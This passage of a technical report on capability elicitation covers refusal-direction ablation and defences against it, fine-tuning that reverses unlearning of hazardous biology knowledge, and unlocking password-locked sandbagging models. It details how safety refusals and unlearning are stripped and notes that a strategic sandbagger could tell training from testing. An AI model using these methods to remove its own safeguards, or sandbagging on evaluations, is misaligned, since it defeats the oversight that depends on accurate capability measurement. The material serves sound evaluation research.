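Joad and colleagues offer a partial reconciliation. Their 11 directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. They attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others that affect the style of the refusal. When they ablated the safety direction, the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their supposed abilities. This could affect a capability test. For example, a model may decline a laboratory-planning task by saying it is only a text program, and ablating a direction computed from criminal requests may not prevent that refusal.

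Removing one averaged direction is a sensible first attempt. If the model still refuses, the evaluator should use a wider range of prompts and then try removing several directions.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers and can make or reverse the decision to refuse there, whereas an ordinary chat model has to decide before its first word. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested ablation on four reasoning models, using one direction computed from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain-of-thought tokens. The table shows the share of 487 held-out prompts, some harmful and some borderline, on which each model refused or gave little help.

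| Model | Before ablation | After, direction from the end of the prompt | After, direction from the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

These are large reductions, but the method worked less well on the hardest prompts. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b averaged only about 0.5 to 0.6 for useful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the end-of-prompt direction, 40% of gpt-oss-20b's attempts on these prompts never finished, and some of its reasoning fell into endless loops or gibberish. The attempts that did finish scored highly.

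The damage to general ability was also greater. On three demanding tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, the ablated models typically lost 5% to 30% of their original scores. A model able to score 60% on a biology test could then score between 42% and 57%, and an evaluator might blame the shortfall on missing knowledge. MMLU might not detect this damage. Some models, including Qwen3-8B, kept steady MMLU scores after ablation, but that test allowed only four tokens per answer, too few for long reasoning.

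The chain of thought can also counteract an intervention. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without intervention. They pushed its activations away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of r, which is related to ablation but not identical. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when it kept its original chain of thought and rewrote only its answer, 70% when it had no chain of thought, and 94% when it wrote a new one under the intervention. An evaluator should therefore apply ablation from the first token of the reasoning, though the study covers only one small model.

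### Models that resist ablation

The way developers write refusals may partly explain why one direction often suffices. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to the first tokens of the refusals in its training data. If most refusals open with the same words, training pushes the activations in much the same way each time. More varied openings spread the change over more dimensions, and ablation then has a weaker effect.

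Developers can deliberately make refusal harder to remove. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes fine-tuning that spreads the refusal signal over a longer reply. Ablation cut refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary models, but models trained this way still refused more than 90% of the time. They also lost more general ability and coherence under ablation than the ordinary models did. Another defence edits the weights to hide the direction from anyone who looks for it by averaging activations. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, reports that this defence raised refusal after ablation by only 2.2 points in Llama-3-8B and 14.7 in Gemma-2-9B.

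*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews further defences, with mixed results. One form of adversarial training cut the success of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. But defences designed against harmful fine-tuning failed in 79% to 98% of cases when an attacker could choose the best of 96 single-layer edits. The most troublesome defence for an evaluator trains the model to give false answers to hazardous requests rather than relying on refusal, so after ablation the model would appear willing to answer but to lack the knowledge.

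Young also tested whether newer models resist this edit more, comparing an older and a newer release in each of five pairs. An automated tool had 100 attempts to find the best edit for each model, and a separate classifier counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After the tool removed one or more directions, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older ones. Resistance depended on the pair, the method and the search budget. With simple averaging, Gemma-4-31B refused more after the edit than before.

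In the Gemma pair, the newer model's extra resistance came entirely from prompts about malicious code, and it was easier to edit than the older model on the public sets of harmful prompts. Someone testing computer intrusion could therefore see refusals vanish on a standard benchmark while the model still refused intrusion requests. This is another reason to count refusals on requests from the target domain.

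The measured refusal rate also depends on the counting method. Yang and colleagues hand-labelled 50 replies from their reasoning model and found that a search for stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a classifier caught 84%. Young found no such undercount on average, but phrase counts still differed from the classifier's by about 7 points per model.

### What a change in score means

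Ablation cannot teach a model virology, because the evaluator computes r̂ from requests without showing the model any answers, and then only removes that direction from the activations. If a model refuses a set of open-ended virology questions but answers them correctly after ablation, the knowledge was already in its weights. This is stronger evidence of existing knowledge than a gain from fine-tuning, which may have taught the model the answers. The improvement must still exceed what ablating a random direction produces, and the grader must check that the answers are correct.

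A score that doesn't change after ablation is harder to interpret. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused WMDP questions in their original multiple-choice form, even questions they usually refused in open-ended form. Llama's activations on the multiple-choice versions were close to those for harmless prompts, and removing the refusal direction barely changed which letter it chose. Llama was also about as accurate on questions it refused in open-ended form as on those it answered. WMDP-Bio scores are therefore useful for checking that ablation hasn't damaged the model, but they can't measure how much ability refusal was hiding.

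The same problem arises with sandbagging models, because their deliberate wrong answers may not depend on the refusal direction. Researchers have adapted ablation to other kinds of suppression, for example by removing directions that unlearning created or by disabling attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in sandbagging models. Each adaptation needs its own way of finding what to remove.

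Even when ablation stops a model from refusing, it may not make the model much better at the task. Young cites a study of security tasks in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tests this by asking models specialised for programming to insert a common database vulnerability into real Python files, then checking the results with three automated detectors. According to Young, the edited models complied, but their size limited how often they succeeded. If the edit did not damage the model, this pattern suggests that the model also lacked the ability to do what it had refused.

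### Compared with anti-refusal training

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning on Llama-3 8B. To build the fine-tuning data, they had Mistral 7B write five answers to each harmful request and kept 243 request–answer pairs that passed their filters. Training a rank-16 adapter on these pairs took about ten minutes on one GPU. After fine-tuning, the share of replies containing refusal phrases fell to 0%, compared with 1% under ablation, and the share judged safe fell to 8%, compared with 15%. Fine-tuning was slightly more effective at producing harmful answers, but it disturbed the model more. Its average loss on text the original model had written rose from 0.195 to 0.273, compared with 0.213 under ablation.

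Both methods have low computing costs, and ablation cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Ablation's larger advantage is that it needs no harmful answers as training data. Reinforcement learning is much more expensive but may still be the better choice for reasoning models. OpenAI's anti-refusal training preserved the larger gpt-oss model's score on graduate-level science questions, while ablation usually made smaller reasoning models somewhat less capable.

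Ablation requires access to the model's weights or to its activations as it runs. A developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them either kind of access, so an outside evaluator may be able to fine-tune a model but not ablate its refusal direction.

When ablation and training are both possible, it is worth running ablation first and comparing the scores. If the ablated model does better on the target test, training probably made the trained model's answers careless or left some of its reluctance in place. If the trained model does better, and its training data contained nothing from the target domain, ablation probably damaged the model or missed some refusals. In either case, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

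## Fine-tuning on unrelated text to undo unlearning

An evaluator who has no harmful requests to use for anti-refusal training or direction ablation can instead fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles or everyday instructions, and then test it in the target domain. In published experiments, this has weakened refusals and restored much of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to erase.

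Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ordinary data can weaken refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies to 330 harmful instructions. The share of replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Refusals about malware and fraud weakened more than others. Training instead on 100 openly harmful examples raised the shares to 91.8% and 80.0%.

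Fine-tuning on data without harmful content could work nearly as well if the data taught obedience. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model called itself an absolutely obedient agent and carried out innocent requests. After training on these conversations and with the same persona in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.3% and Llama 72.1%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that well-chosen harmless examples could still undo refusal training two years later, but an evaluator should measure the effect on a 2026 model rather than assume it.

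### Two unlearning methods and a baseline

Nobody expects refusal training to erase knowledge, but that is the purpose of unlearning, so recovery after unlearning is the more surprising result. Łucki and colleagues studied it in Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model with seven billion weights. They compared three ways of suppressing its knowledge of hazardous biology:

- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP test, trains a few early layers to fill the activations with noise when a text touches on a hazardous subject.
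- NPO (negative preference optimisation) lowers the probability of correct answers to hazardous questions, while a second term in the training preserves answers to harmless ones.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a standard form of safety training and served as the baseline. It taught the model to prefer a stock refusal to the correct answer.

The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. The protected versions scored 29.9% (RMU), 29.5% (NPO) and 27.9% (DPO), not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The DPO score is low even though this way of scoring ignores refusals, because DPO had trained the model to avoid the correct letter as well as to refuse. NPO and DPO also lowered the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1% and 49.7% respectively, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

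The researchers then fine-tuned each version with a low-rank adapter, using 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set (the hazardous texts that unlearning should remove), the retain set (texts it should preserve) or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made three passes over the examples and updated the adapter after each one, so ten examples gave 30 updates.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent, with the recovery fraction R in brackets. The ceiling is 64.4%.

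| Treatment | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 (0.92) | 52.7 (0.66) | 57.0 (0.80) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (0.94) | 47.4 (0.51) | 57.3 (0.81) |
| Direction ablation, using the original model | 64.7 (1.01) | 45.1 (0.45) | 50.7 (0.62) |
| Direction ablation without the original model, better of two versions | 54.6 (0.72) | 49.4 (0.57) | 56.1 (0.77) |

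For example, RMU has R = (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5, or about 0.92. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples lowered MMLU by less than two points. All three versions recovered fully with 1,000 retain-set examples.

After fine-tuning on ten excerpts of at most 1,024 tokens each, the RMU version gained 31.7 points on a test of 1,273 questions, or about 400 more correct answers. Ten excerpts could hardly have taught the model that much, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already. The argument is weaker for the runs with 1,000 examples, which contained enough general biology to teach the model something.

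### How unrelated was the text?

The retain set is disjoint from the forget set, but it consists of general biology papers, which are close to the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Łucki and colleagues call it unrelated information, which overstates the difference, since an evaluator who trains on it is still training on biology. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) notes that the two sets come from the same source and reports an average overlap of 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of words.

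Some of the training examples also resembled the test in format. The researchers fine-tuned the RMU version on plain text, but for NPO and DPO they had a language model turn the documents into four-option multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP. Fine-tuning therefore trained these two versions to pick the right letter, which their earlier training had suppressed.

WikiText is a better test of unrelated data than the retain set, which is general biology text. Łucki and colleagues plot the WikiText results as a separate curve, but the scores they state for 10 and 1,000 examples are all for the retain set. The 61.6% is therefore evidence about fine-tuning on biology text, not about the effect of ten Wikipedia articles.

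Doshi and Stickland (2024) give the clearest figures for generic text in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They applied RMU and an older method, LLMU, separately to Zephyr-7B-β and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the model worse at predicting those texts. The four unlearned models scored between 3.0% and 18.5% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, the two Zephyr models scored about 66%, compared with 66.3% for the original, and the two Llama models scored about 72% to 73%, compared with 71.0% for the original.

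Doshi and Stickland also tried to make the models forget biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set and the biology and medicine subjects of MMLU as the test. The Zephyr model treated with RMU recovered least, rising from 9.7% to 59.9% against an original 64.6% (R = 0.91). They report results after 1,000 training steps but say that 100 were enough in most cases. A broad sample of the web contains some biology, but 100 steps of it probably contain far too little to reteach the whole subject.

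Part of this recovery came from the models answering questions again. Several unlearned models had scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they often failed to give a usable answer. The Llama model treated with LLMU got 3.0% of all WMDP-Bio questions right but 59.4% of those it answered, so it must have left about 95% unanswered, and the unlearning had barely hidden its knowledge. The recovery of the RMU models is harder to explain this way, since before fine-tuning they got only 30% to 39% right even when they answered.

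Prompting had raised these models' scores much less. The best of many rephrasings, translations and prompts with worked examples from other subjects raised the Zephyr RMU model from 14.6% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio, and the Llama RMU model from 10.8% to 21.3%. An evaluator with only chat access would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Ablating the directions that unlearning created

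Łucki and colleagues also adapted direction ablation to unlearning. At each layer, they ablated a separate direction, computed as the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous questions. This fully restored the RMU model's performance, with a score of 64.7%, but the NPO and DPO models reached only 45.1% and 50.7%.

This procedure uses prompts written from the forget set, so it is not domain-agnostic. It also uses the original model, which an outside evaluator will rarely have. In a second version, the researchers used only the unlearned model and compared its activations on hazardous prompts with those on harmless text from either WikiText or MMLU. The RMU model recovered to 52.5% with WikiText and 54.6% with MMLU. The NPO model reached 49.4% with WikiText, which was better than before, and the DPO model reached 56.1% with MMLU.

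This second version is much more practical, but it still needs hazardous prompts, even if it doesn't need answers to them. Its best scores also depend on choosing the harmless text after seeing the results. Small differences between the two versions deserve little weight, because DPO with the original model's help scores 50.7% in the main results and 56.1% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same procedure.

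For NPO and DPO, fine-tuning on ten harmless examples recovered more than any form of ablation. For RMU, ablation using the original model was slightly better than fine-tuning, and ablation without it was clearly worse. Since ablation cannot add knowledge, the RMU result also confirms that unlearning had not removed the knowledge from the weights.

### Why so little training is enough

A common explanation, the wrapper hypothesis, is that training after pretraining mostly adds a thin layer of control over abilities that remain intact. Further training on almost anything may then disrupt that layer and expose the abilities. Deeb and Roger cite Jain and colleagues, who studied models trained on artificial tasks, as observing that fine-tuning's changes can be superficial and easy to reverse.

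RMU fits this description almost by design. It minimises

L = E_forget ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

where M(t) is the model's activation for token t at a chosen layer, M₀(t) is the original model's activation there, u is a fixed random vector, c sets its size and α is the weight on preserving other knowledge. E_forget and E_retain are averages over the two sets of texts. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations on other text as they were. Neither term rewards deleting a fact. In Zephyr, RMU altered layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32, so the remaining layers still held whatever they had held before.

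Other experiments by Łucki and colleagues support this picture:

- Ablation at layers 5 to 7 alone was enough to recover all the knowledge from the RMU model, and ablation at layer 7 alone brought it to 56.7%.
- Deleting between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights, chosen because they mattered for hazardous text and not for general ability, raised every version's score by at least ten points. Deleting weights cannot add knowledge.
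- RMU's noise seemed to depend on particular words. In one question it set in at the first piece of the word "virulence" and affected every later token. When the researchers broke up such words with stray characters, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original on the same altered questions.
- One trial version of the DPO model, trained only on prompts in chat format, scored 28.7% in that format and 46.8% without it.

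The last of these suggests a free check. Before training anything, an evaluator can run the test both with and without the chat format.

Failing to find knowledge in a model's activations is weak evidence that its weights lack it. Łucki and colleagues tried to read the model's multiple-choice answer from the activations at each layer. For the RMU model, accuracy never exceeded 31.8% at any layer, but 30 fine-tuning updates on general biology restored most of its score.

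NPO fits the hypothesis less well. It resisted fine-tuning, ablation and pruning better than RMU or DPO did, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearns more deeply. It also damaged general ability more than RMU did. The NPO model recovered fully after fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples, but that many general biology questions might have retaught it part of what it had lost.

Recovery also depends on how the model learned the facts. Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on facts that models had learned in pretraining and on invented birthdays they had taught a model by fine-tuning. Their recovery rate, which compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining, was at least 88% for the pretraining facts, but below 35% for the birthdays with two of the three unlearning methods. They suspect that the fine-tuned facts were superficial and therefore easier to remove.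 If so, experiments on invented facts overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove real hazardous knowledge.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning can change a model's outputs while leaving intact an underlying distribution that contains the knowledge. It also proposes that fine-tuning on loosely related text can strengthen this distribution, even if the text includes none of the deleted examples. This theory, too, covers knowledge installed by fine-tuning but not by pretraining, which is where most dangerous knowledge would come from.

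### Does closer text work better?

Many studies of "relearning" use text much nearer to the target than Wikipedia, so their results are weaker evidence about domain-agnostic elicitation. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) picked 15 unlearned WMDP questions, found public articles on their subjects, and had GPT write general background paragraphs from them, making sure that none directly answered a test question. In one example, GPT-4 gave a Zephyr model's answer about influenza a score of 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after training on two public articles that covered the same topic but did not give the answer.

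In another experiment, Llama-2-7b had to recover the name Hermione Granger after retraining on Harry Potter passages that never mentioned her. It succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when the unlearning had gone further. More retraining did not always help, and in a parallel test with fictional authors, the success rate fell after 40 steps of it. An evaluator should therefore test the model at several points during retraining and keep the best score.

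Deeb and Roger used 628 supposedly unlearned facts to recover 157 others, mostly of the same kind. Their MMLU dataset came closer to what an evaluator without data from the target domain needs. They divided the MMLU subjects into broad categories that share little information, unlearned five of them, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. Recovery was again above 88%. Retraining on one unlearned subject can therefore bring back another, if the same unlearning process hid both and the evaluator knows what else that process covered.

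*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning the unlearned models on the forget set, the retain set and WikiText in separate runs. A single update on 64 excerpts from the retain set raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen content. The strongest attack on a model treated this way raised its score from 26% to 66%, compared with 70% for the original model.

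Of these runs, only their WikiText run is domain-agnostic. Across 65 unlearned models, its pattern of successes was more like that of prompt-based attacks than that of fine-tuning on biology. A model that recovers after training on biology papers may therefore not recover after training on Wikipedia. The length of the WikiText run is unclear. The main text says that every fine-tuning run used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, but the list of settings shows 50 updates and 400 examples for this one.

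*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, includes harmless training sets that vary in their relevance to the unlearned data. All of them reversed unlearning to some extent, and those that overlapped more with it worked better. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared syntax matters more than a shared topic. If that is right, an evaluator could recover a good deal of the suppressed capability by fine-tuning on harmless questions that copy the test's wording and layout, without any content from the target domain.

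| Study | Training text | Closeness to the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Stickland | General web pages | Unrelated, apart from whatever biology the web contains | Original score regained or nearly so |
| Łucki and colleagues | Ten general biology examples | Neighbouring subject | R from 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Che and colleagues | 64 general biology excerpts | Neighbouring subject | Over 25 points regained for six of eight methods |
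| Hu and colleagues | Harry Potter passages without the missing name | Same books | Name recovered over 70% of the time after light unlearning |
| Deeb and Roger | Other unlearned facts | Same kind of fact, or another subject unlearned with it | At least 88% of the retrained original's accuracy |

An evaluator who wants to avoid teaching the model the subject should start with generic text. If that doesn't restore the capability, text from a neighbouring subject is a stronger test, but the evaluator then needs to check that any gain didn't come from answers in the text.

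### Unlearning designed to survive further training

Developers of unlearning methods now try to make them resist this kind of recovery. An early attempt, TAR (tamper attack resistance), trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In tests by Che and colleagues, the strongest attack raised the TAR model's score on the unlearned material only from 28% to 36%. But the model's score on a conversation test had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it often struggled to write fluently. A model this impaired is of little use to its developer, and its failure to recover is weak evidence about unlearning in working models.

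Several methods from 2025 and 2026 report better combinations of resistance and usefulness, but the tests behind them differ:

- *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) is the most directly relevant, since it targets fine-tuning that the developer did not foresee. Its method, ILU, adds a penalty during unlearning that is meant to keep the result stable under later training. The experiments unlearn the WMDP biology texts from Zephyr-7B-β.
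- *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested its method with data similar to the forget set but distinct from it. Accuracy stayed below 40% after five passes, while most rival methods returned to about 50%. Guessing would have scored about 35%.
- *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With two parts, retraining on the second brought the first back to at most 41%, compared with 51% under ordinary RMU. Retraining on the first brought the second back to 53%, compared with 48% under RMU, so the protection worked in only one direction.
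- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component called MCU to existing methods, aimed at minor components of the model's representations. It lowered accuracy after relearning on WMDP-Bio, on the WMDP computer security questions and on a set of historical dates. A rival approach that smooths the training landscape gave inconsistent gains and often made the model less useful.

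It is encouraging when an unlearned model resists fine-tuning on data close to the forget set, because such data usually recovers more of the suppressed capability than generic text does. Some harmless datasets might still recover it, particularly if a dataset's syntax matters as much as its topic.

Such claims also depend on how thoroughly evaluators test the model. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, an earlier method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text so that fine-tuning will not restore them. They tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and found settings at which the protected model became as accurate as the original after the same training. An evaluator who fine-tunes an unlearned model once, at one learning rate, and sees no improvement has therefore learned very little about what its weights contain.

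## Unlocking models that hide ability behind a password

A model that sandbags may answer every question, so its low score looks like that of a weaker model. Researchers know of only a few natural cases to practise on, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones, called password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. An experimenter can try an elicitation method on such a model without the password, then use the password to measure how much ability the method missed.

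### How to lock a model

Locking requires a strong model and a weak one. The experimenter fine-tunes the strong model on two sets of examples together:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

The model learns to answer well when the password surrounds the problem and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiment, the strong model was a DeepSeek coding model with seven billion weights, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, with one billion. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes using the same technique to make Cedar and Oak, two models for a blind test, because a weaker model's real mistakes look more natural than invented ones.

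The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop other phrases from unlocking the ability, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples. The wrong passwords included chess openings and remarks about swordfish.

A locked model's score with the password is its ceiling, and its score without the password is the default. The recovery fraction R can fall short of 1 even when the model no longer needs the password to use its hidden ability. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations left the model well below its ceiling, while fine-tuning on the strong model's explanations nearly closed the gap. The reference explanations were good, but probably too different from what the locked model would have written.

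When the demonstrations came from the same task as the test, a single one often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and maths, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because each demonstrated answer is only one letter. The researchers made 64 to 256 passes over a set of four demonstrations and chose the number of passes by accuracy on test problems. An evaluator would need target-domain questions with known answers to choose it the same way.

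Reinforcement learning on programming problems also recovered most of that ability. It worked much less well on maths problems, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution that could be rewarded.

### Training on one locked subject to unlock another

The experiments most relevant to domain-agnostic elicitation used 512 demonstrations from one subject to unlock others. Greenblatt and colleagues divided a set of competition maths problems by subject (algebra, geometry and numbers) and separately by difficulty. They divided MMLU into science and engineering, biology and medicine (which included virology), law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both programming and maths, then trained it on only one.

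Training on one subject usually raised the average score about as much as training on 512 demonstrations from all subjects. Transfer was essentially complete within maths and strong between maths and programming. On MMLU, transfer depended on which group of subjects the demonstrations came from.

The researchers then gave each subject its own password, which made the test harder because unlocking one subject might not unlock the others. Training on one subject still unlocked the rest about as well, even with few demonstrations. Before this training, however, these models scored higher without the password and lower with it than models with a single password, so there was less hidden performance to recover.

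The MMLU prompts stated the subject, which should have helped the model treat biology differently from law. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the training transferred across subjects anyway because giving true answers in general is more salient to the model than giving true answers in biology. Learning to answer correctly in every subject may be easier for the model than learning to do so only in law.

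An evaluator could exploit this by training the model on correct answers in physics or law and then testing it on virology. But in these experiments, the model was underperforming in every subject that supplied demonstrations, and the same was true in Deeb and Roger's experiment on unlearned MMLU subjects. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging in virology may not know whether the model is also sandbagging in law.

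### Training on subjects outside the lock

In a variation closer to this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out of the locking data and later trained the model on demonstrations from that subject. The paper's main text describes this training as not very effective, but a caption in the appendix describes it as needing about as much data as it did with ordinary locked models. The appendix plots the results without stating the scores.

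The two descriptions are consistent if "not very effective" means no better than usual. The researchers tested whether the omitted subject offered a shortcut, and it didn't, because the lock had spread to that subject too. The experiment shows that a crude lock can spread beyond the subjects an experimenter applies it to, which is good news for an evaluator who can train only on neighbouring subjects. It doesn't establish that training on an unlocked subject has little effect.

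*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* more directly tests training on subjects where a model is doing its best. The researchers used a system prompt to tell gpt-oss-20b to give plausible wrong answers to Olympiad maths problems and to try its best at everything else. They then fine-tuned it on answers written by gpt-4.1-nano. None of the data in the table below contained Olympiad maths.

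| Training data | Sandbagging prompt present in training and test | Sandbagging prompt present only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to coding problems | Worked well | Failed |
| Chat replies in the style of a pirate | Worked well | Failed |
| Good code in response to requests for faulty code | Not reported | Worked |
| Ordinary code in response to requests for pirate-style comments | Not reported | Worked |

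Where training worked, it recovered a substantial part of the model's maths ability. The last row was a control, in which the model was trained to ignore a request about pirates. If the third kind of training had taught an aversion to sandbagging, it should have worked better than the control, but both worked. Tests with unrelated instructions, such as saying the word "cat" three times, showed that the model had become worse at following its system prompt in general. This explains why it stopped sandbagging, and why the same training might not work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

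The first two rows suggest why the choice of training subject matters. If a model gives the correct word probability p, the training signal on that word's raw score is proportional to 1 − p. A sandbagging model might give the word a probability of 0.05, and a model already doing its best might give it 0.95, which would make the signal 19 times as strong for the sandbagging model. Demonstrations in a locked subject therefore train the model directly against the lock, while those in an unlocked subject mostly reinforce what it already does. Demonstrations in an unlocked subject can still weaken the lock by accident, for example by damaging the model's ability to follow instructions.

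Such accidents seem to be common when the sandbagging comes from training rather than a prompt. The researchers struggled to train sandbaggers that could withstand even the pirate chat, so they left trained sandbaggers out of the study. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a milder version of this when fine-tuning locked models on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised accuracy on two of their four tasks, even though the lock had trained the models to give exactly such answers. An evaluator with only unrelated chat data therefore has a reasonable chance of opening a simple trained lock, but failure would provide little evidence about a more selective one.

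With reasoning models, a demonstration may also not match the model's own chain of thought. In one case, gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought included a plan to use a list of precomputed prime factors, but the demonstrated code did something else. Training on such mismatches made the model worse at maths even when it wasn't instructed to sandbag. Leaving the reasoning section empty during training avoided the damage. However, the model then reasons during the test but not during training, and a strategic sandbagger could use that difference to tell training from testing.

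### Locks that are harder to open

A lock added by brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove, as the wrapper hypothesis would predict. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models of 18 million weights, which learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned all 32 functions first and the lock afterwards. Others were trained with the lock from the start, and their training examples without the password had answers in which half of the functions did nothing.

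The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent as those locked after training. Using more data to lock a model after training also made it harder to unlock. Fairly few demonstrations were still enough to unlock every model. The experiment is too artificial to give a safety margin for large models, but it suggests that results from fine-tuned locks somewhat overstate how easy unlocking is.

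Circuit breaking produces a tougher lock by changing the model's internal processing as well as its answers. Hofstätter and colleagues introduced circuit-broken locks in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a comparison of elicitation techniques. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, describe how they made their own version. They first locked a model in the ordinary way and then trained it to minimise

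L = α · E_without[ReLU(cos(h, h₀))] + E_with‖h − h₀‖²

where h is an activation in the model during training, h₀ is the ordinary locked model's activation on the same input, and α is a weight. E_without and E_with are averages over prompts without and with the password. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first term vanishes once h is perpendicular to h₀ or points away from it. The second keeps the activations unchanged when the password is present. The researchers applied this to a band of layers between 30% and 80% of the way through the model.

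Tan and colleagues tried to open both kinds of lock by editing activations. Like direction ablation, their "reference graft" changes an activation x along one direction. It uses the direction v, of length 1, that points from the average activation while sandbagging to the average while answering honestly:

x′ = x + (t − v·x) v

Grafting sets the component along v to t, its average value in honest runs, whereas ablation would set it to zero. The experiments tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. The sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking.

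A graft at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 models without circuit breaking, and the median recovery was 96%. It recovered almost nothing in the circuit-broken models. According to Tan and colleagues, early layers in an ordinary lock record the intention to sandbag along one direction, and a later layer uses it to choose the answer, so an edit between them works. In a circuit-broken model, they argue, every layer in the band changes the whole activation at once, so no single edit comes at the right time. They also report that Hofstätter and colleagues had found that ordinary activation steering (adding a direction to the activations) largely failed on circuit-broken models.

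*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that grafting recovered hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Grafting also recovered programming ability in three specialised coding models, but it was fragile in Qwen3-4B, a general reasoning model, and made that model's writing less fluent.

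Grafting needs no demonstrations, but it needs examples of the model answering honestly. Tan and colleagues computed v from 40 questions, each run in an honest and a sandbagging condition, and used 20 more with known answers to choose the layer. An evaluator who can already get honest answers in a subject hardly needs elicitation there, so a graft is useful mainly if the direction computed in one subject carries over to another. Tan and colleagues tested transfer only between two sets of science questions, where recovery stayed similar.

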